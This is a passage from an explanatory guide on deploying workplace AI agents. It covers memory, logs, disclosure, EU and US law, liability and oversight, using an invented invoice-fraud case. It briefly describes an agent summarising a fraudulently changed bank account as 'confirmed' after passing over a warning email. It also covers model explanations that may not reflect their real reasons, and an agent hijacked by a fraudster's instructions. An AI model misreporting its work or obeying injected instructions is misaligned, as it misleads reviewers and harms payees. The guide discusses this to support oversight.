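Such inferences can easily be wrong. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's score for predicting when they wanted help rose from 0.20 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. Watching people for longer evidently made its predictions much better, but they were still often wrong. Coco's links between statements and notes could help users find the source of a wrong inference, if the app lets them see both.

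### What a dot remembers

At launch in September, a dot kept what it had saved from an app even after its user disconnected the app. Users couldn't view or edit individual memories and could only reset the whole dot. Tom's Guide reported on 4 December that disconnecting an app still leaves saved information in place and that users can't delete individual memories. The article doesn't cover whether users can now view them, so a user should check before connecting anything sensitive. An employee who connects a work inbox for a week and then changes their mind may have to choose between losing everything the dot has learned and leaving an unknown amount of the inbox in its memory.

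Other products give users more control. Since August, Anthropic has let users view, edit and delete anything Claude remembers from chats and from Cowork, its tool for longer tasks. Claude leaves topics such as health and beliefs out of this memory unless the user turns them on. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Duet, so Duet may work differently. When people use OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, OpenAI deletes the contents of a page as soon as it has summarised them and deletes the summary within seven days. Users who turn on browser memories can view them.

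A delete button may still remove less than a user expects. In ordinary ChatGPT, deleting a chat can leave behind a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete it from saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. Even then, it may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. A list of memories may also be incomplete. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a system that combines information from past conversations into a profile, and reports that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it.

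### How far activity logs help

A dot's user can open its cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the activity view added in December also shows what the dot is watching in the background. But the user can learn little from current activity about what the dot read last month or concluded from it.

People can answer such questions from a full log, but few will read one. If the invoice agent opens four records for each of its 500 invoices a day, it adds 2,000 entries to the log daily and 40,000 a month. The clerk can search the log for something specific, such as whether the agent opened a supplier's medical certificate. For everyday use, the harness should report exceptions, such as the first time the agent reads a new folder or contacts a new address.

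The log should also show what the agent saved and what it inferred, with a link to the source. It doesn't need copies of the documents, which would create another store of private information. If only the clerk can open the log, the purchasing staff whose emails appear in it can't see what the agent saved or inferred from those emails.

### Visible and invisible observers

Colleagues are in a weaker position than users because someone else chose to use the agent. How much they can do about it depends largely on whether they can see the agent.

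Claude Meetings, which Anthropic began releasing to Team and Enterprise customers in November, joins Google Meet calls as a visible participant. It takes notes, answers questions and prepares documents during the call. Because everyone can see it, they can object before saying anything confidential, although a junior employee may hesitate to ask a manager to remove it.

Slack agents are less noticeable. OpenAI says a user must add @ChatGPT to a channel before it can respond to new messages there, so members have at least a sign of its presence. Claude Tag also belongs to the channel, but it usually stays silent, so colleagues can easily forget that it reads every message. Any of them can switch off its automatic replies, but Anthropic describes this as controlling when Claude speaks and doesn't say that it stops Claude from reading. A team that wants a private conversation should hold it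 in a channel without the agent.

An agent that observes a user's screen may give the user's colleagues no sign that it is watching. If a colleague messages a Coco user about a divorce, Coco's screenshots will include the message. Coco's observer can run entirely on the user's machine, which keeps the raw screenshots away from outside companies. But the observer also writes notes, which can mention the colleague, and sends them to a second agent that carries out tasks. If a deployer runs that second agent in the cloud, some of the notes will leave the machine.

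Demi, a commercial assistant for Mac computers, draws on meetings, emails, business tools and screen activity to find promises its user has made and prepare the follow-up, according to CIOL, an Indian technology news site. The user approves messages and important changes to records. This protects colleagues and customers from some unwanted actions, but they can still be unaware that Demi is taking notes on what they say.

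| Agent | What colleagues can see | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Meetings | A participant in the call | Normally the meeting's host, by removing it |
| ChatGPT tasks triggered by Slack | @ChatGPT in the channel | The task's owner |
| Claude Tag | Claude in the channel, usually silent | Any member, but only for automatic replies |
| Coco | Nothing, unless the user tells them | The user, through a sleep mode that stops observation |
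| Demi | Nothing, unless the user tells them | The user |

An employer should set rules for disclosing agents rather than rely on each employee's courtesy. It can publish a list of the agents it allows, showing where each one reads information and whom to contact about it. It can also require staff to announce any agent that listens to a call or observes a screen.

Under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. An agent that looks for software bugs in a team channel wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate its workers' performance would. The same agent could therefore become high-risk if a manager started asking it which engineers were slowest to reply. In either case, the GDPR requires the employer to tell people how it uses their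 personal data.

### Outsiders who receive the agent's messages

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders often don't know they are dealing with an agent. Most of the 30 widely used agents it covers did not disclose by default, either to their users or to third parties, that they were AI. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from, according to the index's *Further Details*. Some of the others were designed to get past systems that block automated visitors.

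The agents' makers also disclose little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with 17% of all entries. The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from internal safety tests.

The Index draws on public documents and correspondence, and its researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Data collection stopped at the end of 2025, before dots, Duet and Muse launched. A deployer should send a test message to check whether a newer agent identifies itself, rather than assume that it will.

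Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty should apply if the invoice agent exchanges emails with a supplier's bookkeeper on its own. If the agent only drafts a query and the clerk approves and sends it, the bookkeeper is arguably dealing with the clerk, so the article probably doesn't require a notice.

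Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, with an exception for routine editing help. A bookkeeper reading an email wouldn't see this hidden mark. For text, the article requires a visible label only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

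The company can easily disclose the agent's role by having the harness add a fixed line to every message, such as "Our AI agent drafted this email and Maria Jones approved it." The line must be true, so the harness should name Maria only if she approved that particular message.

### What the law gives affected people

Job applicants have some of the clearest rights to be told when AI is used. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers of listed high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. An employer must therefore tell applicants about such a system even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

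But the article covers only individuals, and only in listed uses. It does not apply to a supplier whose invoice is on hold, and probably not to the private insurer's physiotherapy patients described earlier. It also requires less than many people would want, since a deployer can comply without explaining why it rejected someone.

The GDPR goes further for decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22. An organisation must tell people that it makes such decisions and what the likely consequences are, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet case. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its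 result.

The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. They suggested the company might satisfy this duty by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

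It is hard to find the real reason for a recommendation when the agent runs on a language model. If asked why it recommended refusing a physiotherapy claim, the model will produce a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Suppose the stated reason is that the therapist's note records full recovery. The insurer could test this by running the claim again with the note changed to record continuing pain. If the agent recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the original note and in three of 20 with the changed one, the insurer can tell the patient with some confidence that the note mattered. If it still recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the changed note, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

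The patient may lose the right to an explanation under Article 22 if an employee has genuinely reviewed the case, because the decision is then no longer solely automated, even if the agent's recommendation weighed heavily. California's regulations have a similar gap because they don't cover technology whose output a person properly reviews. From 1 January 2027, they require a business that uses covered technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to give people a notice beforehand. The notice must state the specific purpose, how the technology works, and how to exercise any right to opt out or ask for more information. A job applicant screened by an agent whose output a recruiter properly reviews would therefore be entitled to a notice under Article 26(11) of the AI Act but not under California's regulations.

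### Notices that people will read

A common objection is that nobody reads notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a made-up social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. More notices could make this worse, just as reviewers can learn to click without reading when they get more approval requests.

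The objection is right about long documents that people encounter while trying to do something else. Reports of what has happened seem to work better. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave 23 people a tool for controlling what their phone apps could access. After a week with it, they also began receiving messages about how often apps had collected their data. In response, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some further. The study was small and concerned phones, but an agent's harness could easily produce the same kind of message: "This month the agent read 212 emails from the purchasing team and saved nine notes about them."

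The company can also save its notices for moments when someone might act on them. If it attached one to every invoice, it would send 10,000 a month, and suppliers would soon ignore them. It can tell each supplier once when the agent starts work, and again when the agent holds one of that supplier's payments. Under the stricter setting, the agent flags 179 invoices a month, so the company would send at most 179 hold notices a month. It should notify everyone again if the agent gains a new source of information or a new power. For colleagues, a permanent label in the channel or call works better than repeated announcements.

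### A model notice

This notice is for the invoice agent's suppliers:

> An AI agent reads the invoices and emails you send us and checks them against our records. It pays small invoices that match and can hold any payment for up to two working days. A clerk decides the rest. We keep its notes about you for a year. You can see or correct them, or challenge a hold, by phoning the number on your purchase order.

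The notice says "small" instead of "£2,000" because a fraudster who knew the limit could split a forged bill into payments that nobody checks. Suppliers don't need the figure to understand their position. The company also has to make the notice true, for example by setting the harness to delete the notes after a year and making sure whoever answers the phone can lift a hold.

Versions for colleagues and users would need different details, but each should answer these questions:

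- Is this an AI agent, and who runs it?
- What does it read?
- What can it do before a person looks?
- Who decides everything else?
- What does it keep, and for how long?
- How can I see its notes, correct them or challenge the result?

Before sending the notice, the company should show it to a few suppliers and ask them what they would do if a payment didn't arrive. If they don't know whom to phone, the company should rewrite it.

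## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

A company may not learn that it has paid a fraudster until the real supplier phones about the missing payment. It then has to work out who should have prevented the payment, using whatever the harness happened to record.

### A changed bank account

Suppose the missing payment is £38,400 owed to Hartley Packaging, an invented supplier. The company's rules originally blocked the agent from changing bank details, so a clerk had to phone the supplier about every change. In April the manager who set the rules decided this was too slow and moved such changes to "ask first". In June a fraudster breaks into Hartley's email account and sends an invoice for goods Hartley had delivered, with a new account number and a letter confirming it.

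The agent matches the invoice to the order and the delivery note, then proposes updating Hartley's record and paying the invoice. The clerk, Maria Jones, has an hour that day to review 29 proposals. She reads a short summary and approves this one after 40 seconds. The payment goes out on Friday, and Hartley phones three weeks later.

| | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its tools and the standard layout of approval requests | That an agent can't verify a bank account by email, but nothing about this clerk's workload |
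| Deployer (the company) | The clerk's hours and the records the agent could read | That fraudsters target supplier payments; a buyer had also heard that Hartley's email might be compromised |
| Manager | The permission rules and the cut-off for flags | Why the original rule blocked changes to bank details |
| Clerk | Whether to approve, reject or investigate | What the summary said, which did not include the old account number |

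The manager could have prevented the loss most cheaply, by requiring a call to each supplier that changed banks. If 15 suppliers change banks each month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost £125 a month at £50 an hour. The £38,400 lost would have paid for 25 years of calls. Replacing Maria would achieve much less. If clerks using this screen catch 30% of changed accounts in tests with planted errors, another clerk would probably have approved the payment too.

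### Who takes the blame

Maria's name is still on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes how people can blame a failure on someone who had little control over the automated system involved. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. If the company dismisses Maria and leaves the April rule in place, it has used her as a moral crumple zone.

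One of Elish's historical examples is aviation, where the focus stayed on human responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying, according to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. *This morning's Observer column* applies the term "moral crumple zone" to the safety driver of an Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

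Some experimental evidence supports the opposing view, that people are more careful when they know they will have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But those students had reliable instruments to check the aid against. Maria could have opened the supplier record, but she had about two minutes per proposal and nothing on the screen suggested that she should. Making her more anxious about errors would probably lead her to reject more proposals, both good and bad.

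A third view ties responsibility to control over the process. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the invoice-software company Basware says accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive answers for the role they gave the agent, and an employee answers only for decisions they were really able to make. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make adds that every important workflow should have a named owner with the power to change or suspend it.

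This fits the Hartley case best, though it suits software companies to place responsibility with their customers. It can also go wrong if the owner has the title but not the information or power. TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, by an executive at the automation company UiPath, points out that a senior manager can be responsible for an outcome while lacking the evidence to understand it. That manager would take the blame for failures they had little control over, just as a more junior employee might.

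On this view, most of the responsibility lies with the manager who removed the phone call from the process, and with the company if nobody reviewed that change. Maria would deserve much more of it if the rules had required a call and she had ticked "confirmed by phone" without making one, despite having time to. The provider would deserve more if its product had hidden the old account number even when customers asked to display it.

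### Who pays

Legal liability doesn't necessarily follow moral responsibility. Hartley delivered the goods, so the company will usually still owe Hartley the £38,400, although the company may argue that Hartley's poor email security caused the loss.

The company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly said that the customer could travel first and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few deployers would want to rely on the same argument.

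Passing the loss on to the provider is also difficult. Many software contracts cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the agent costs £1,500 a month, the company could recover at most £18,000 of its £38,400 loss, even if the provider were entirely at fault. Some terms leave the customer with the whole loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses an AI agent causes.

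Providers also restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance and financial activities, without human review. A company that let its agent make large payments without such review might therefore breach its contract as well as lose money. However, Maria's 40-second review might be enough to comply.

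#### Can the vendor count as the employer's agent?

An American court is considering whether a vendor of hiring software can be directly liable to the people its product screens. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform, and employers rejected every application, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

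Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* explains that federal employment law covers an employer's "agent", which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the case proceed on claims that its software had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that Workday's tools allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and did not just apply the employers' criteria mechanically.

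The difficulty with this theory is that an agent in the legal sense works under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control the work, since they can change settings, audit results, override a rejection or end the contract. That argument could make almost any supplier an agent, so Chang distinguishes vendors whose software scores or ranks applicants from those that merely store applications.

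Workday denies that its products make hiring decisions. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims proceed, including those under California law and one alleging that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. In November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for a class action and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Lin is due to hear arguments on the class action in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*.

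No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. Even if Workday loses, employers will remain exposed to legal claims. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) advises employers to check what their contracts say about bias testing, audits and compensation for such claims. The ruling wouldn't directly help the invoice company, because the case concerns discrimination law.

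#### Europe's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective.

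The directive would not cover the Hartley loss because only individuals can claim and, according to ActuIA, it covers harm to people but not lost money. It would help someone injured because a defective agent missed an alarm from a medical device, or someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs. A business that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable as the manufacturer even if another company built it.

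Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the law has not changed.

The EU planned an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to revive the directive, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Italy has acted on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September, that lets people harmed by an AI system seek disclosure of evidence, benefit from a presumption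 that the system caused the harm, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
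- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

This timetable also applies to the requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, for telling workers and applicants about them, and for deployers to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. These requirements would not normally apply to the invoice agent. Before those dates, a deployer can still be liable under ordinary contract, employment or data protection law.

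### Two frameworks from Singapore

Singapore has published some of the most specific advice for deployers, in two frameworks. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers agents in any industry. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) developed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and financial technology companies. "At runtime" means while the agent is working.

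| | IMDA's framework | SAFR |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | An industry proposal that creates no regulatory expectations |
| Responsibility | The deployer remains accountable and divides duties among its teams and suppliers | Financial institutions set the limits within which agents act |
| Before an action | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments | The system assesses each proposed action and sends some to a person |
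| Records | Log the agent's steps and prevent anyone from deleting evidence of failures | Record the decision before carrying out the action |

The frameworks overlap, but IMDA's covers the whole organisation while SAFR focuses on the moment before an agent acts. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR addresses what the agent may do, how the institution assesses the agent's proposed actions, and what records the institution keeps for review and remedy. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples of actions SAFR covers.

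The invoice company followed IMDA's advice to have a person approve payments, but still lost £38,400. It fell short of IMDA's advice to audit whether reviewers are effective, review changes to an agent's autonomy, and enforce important limits in software. Assessing each action before execution, as in SAFR, could have held any payment to an account changed within the past 30 days until someone phoned the supplier.

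One of IMDA's case studies describes a strict limit of this kind. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use specific employee records and transfer up to a set total. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits. The invoice company could similarly have the manager approve a fixed list of supplier accounts before each Friday's payments, so that Maria could not add a new account with a click.

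But more checks cost more. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The executive argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human check reduces. That is easy to explain for the phone calls about changed bank accounts, which cost only £125 a month.

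### A record that an outsider can follow

A log entry that reads "payment approved by M. Jones" is accurate, but an investigator could learn almost nothing from it except whom to blame. Someone who has never seen the system should be able to reconstruct what the agent did, what it could have done, and what the reviewer saw. The entry for Hartley's invoice might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
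| Trigger | Email from Hartley's usual address, Tuesday 9 June, 09:12 |
| Data read | Invoice; attached letter; order; delivery note; supplier record 4471; past year's payments |
| Items passed over | Buyer's email of 5 June, "Hartley email hacked?", found in a search but not opened |
| Checks not made | Phone call to supplier; bank's check of the account name |
| Versions | Exact model and harness versions; permission rules version 14, in which D. Shah moved bank changes to "ask first" on 20 April |
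| Proposal as shown | "Update supplier record 4471 and pay £38,400. Matches order and delivery. New account confirmed by supplier." |
| Review | M. Jones, 11:41; 40 seconds; opened no documents; changed nothing; 22nd of 29 proposals that day |
| Action taken | Record updated 11:41; £38,400 sent to the new account on Friday 12 June, 17:00 |
| Outcome | Hartley reported non-payment on 3 July |

The "items passed over" field is the most revealing one here, though it is easy to leave out. It shows that the agent's search found a warning about the fraud, which the agent never opened. The entry also shows that three days passed between approval and payment, so a second check on Thursday could still have stopped the transfer.

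The harness should save the proposal exactly as it appeared on screen. If the provider later adds the old account number to the display, an investigator who opens the case in the new version might wonder how Maria missed it. The harness should also write the entry itself and store it where neither the agent nor the people under investigation can edit it.

Invoices that the agent doesn't flag need a record too, because otherwise nobody can investigate a missed problem. One line with the invoice number, the records the agent read, the score and the versions is usually enough. At the looser setting, that means 585 full entries a month and 9,415 short ones.

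### Actions and reasons

Even a complete record doesn't establish why the agent made its proposal. The log shows that the agent read the fraudster's letter first, but it might have made the same proposal without the letter. The model's own explanation doesn't settle the question either, and IMDA warns that even the reasoning the model wrote at the time may not faithfully explain its actions.

The company can test how much the letter influenced the agent by running the case several times without it, as the insurer could do with the therapist's note. If the agent then rarely proposes the new account, the company should stop it from treating letters as proof. If the agent still usually proposes the new account, it probably accepts whatever account number appears on the latest invoice, and a rule about letters would not fix that.

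These reruns need the documents as they stood on 9 June and the same version of the model. A provider may withdraw that version within months, so a deployer should ask for notice and run any important tests before the withdrawal.

Maria's reasons are uncertain too. According to the record, she opened no documents, but she may have thought the agent had already phoned Hartley, since the summary described the account as "confirmed". Someone should ask her. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk approvals, but a clerk reviewing 29 proposals an hour will soon paste in the same sentence each time. Fields for the number called and the name of the person who answered would be harder to fill in without making the call.

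### Logs and staff privacy

A record that times every decision to the second also shows in detail how Maria works. A manager could use it to rank clerks by speed, which would encourage the quick approvals that caused the loss. If the manager instead ranked clerks higher for spending longer on each file, they might leave files open while they did something else.

But without the log, Maria would struggle to show that she had 29 proposals to review in an hour and that her screen did not display the old account number. Removing reviewers' names and times from the record would protect her privacy day to day but leave her more exposed to blame after a failure.

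A reasonable compromise is to collect the details but restrict who can see them. The manager would normally see only team-wide figures, such as the share of reviews shorter than a minute. After a serious error, an investigator from outside the accounts department could open the entries for that case, and so could Maria. The company should tell staff about these rules in advance and should not use the timings to decide pay or discipline without a separate investigation.

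A company can also keep some parts of the record longer than others. Tax and accounting rules usually require it to keep payment records for years, but it has little reason to keep data on how long each routine review took for that long. It might delete those timings after a year unless they belong to a case under investigation. If it deleted them after a month, some would be gone before a supplier noticed a missing payment.

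### Stopping the agent

Anyone in the accounts department should be able to pause the agent, but only the process owner should be able to restart it. A mistaken pause does little harm. The agent handles about 60 invoices an hour, so an hour's pause delays about 60 invoices by an hour. If Maria had to find the manager before pausing the agent, she might hesitate or lose an afternoon.

A pause can be partial. After Hartley's call, Maria could withdraw the agent's power to pay and to edit records while letting it keep reading invoices and holding suspicious ones. If the agent appears to be following a fraudster's instructions, she should shut it down completely, since it might also release holds or leak information. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the people who approve it can't be reached. Under that rule, a large payment waits if both Maria and her deputy are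 away.

The company also needs a way to work without the agent. Checking all 500 daily invoices by hand at six minutes each would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time clerks could do. The company could instead pay only familiar suppliers whose bank details had not changed and rank the rest by urgency. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills when agents take over their work, so clerks should occasionally practise working without the agent.

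### Reversing a wrong action

The company should phone its bank's fraud team immediately and ask it to contact the receiving bank, which may be able to freeze any money left in the account, though after three weeks there may be none. British banks must reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, but the scheme covers only consumers, very small businesses and small charities. A company with 10,000 invoices a month is too large to qualify and would have to rely on recovering the money or on its insurance.

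Next, a clerk should confirm Hartley's old account number by phone, restore it, and hold any other payments to the fraudster's account. The clerk should search the whole log for the fraudster's account number, because the fraudster may have used it with other suppliers. The clerk should also delete any note in which the agent recorded the change as confirmed, along with anything the agent inferred from that note.

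The company should then pay Hartley what it owes and explain what happened. If the agent held any of Hartley's other invoices or described the supplier as unreliable because of the dispute, the company should correct those records too.

Before restarting payments, the process owner should restore the block on changes to bank details and replay the June invoice in a copy of the system that isn't connected to the bank. The replay should include an attempt to approve the change, because the block has to hold even when a clerk clicks "approve".
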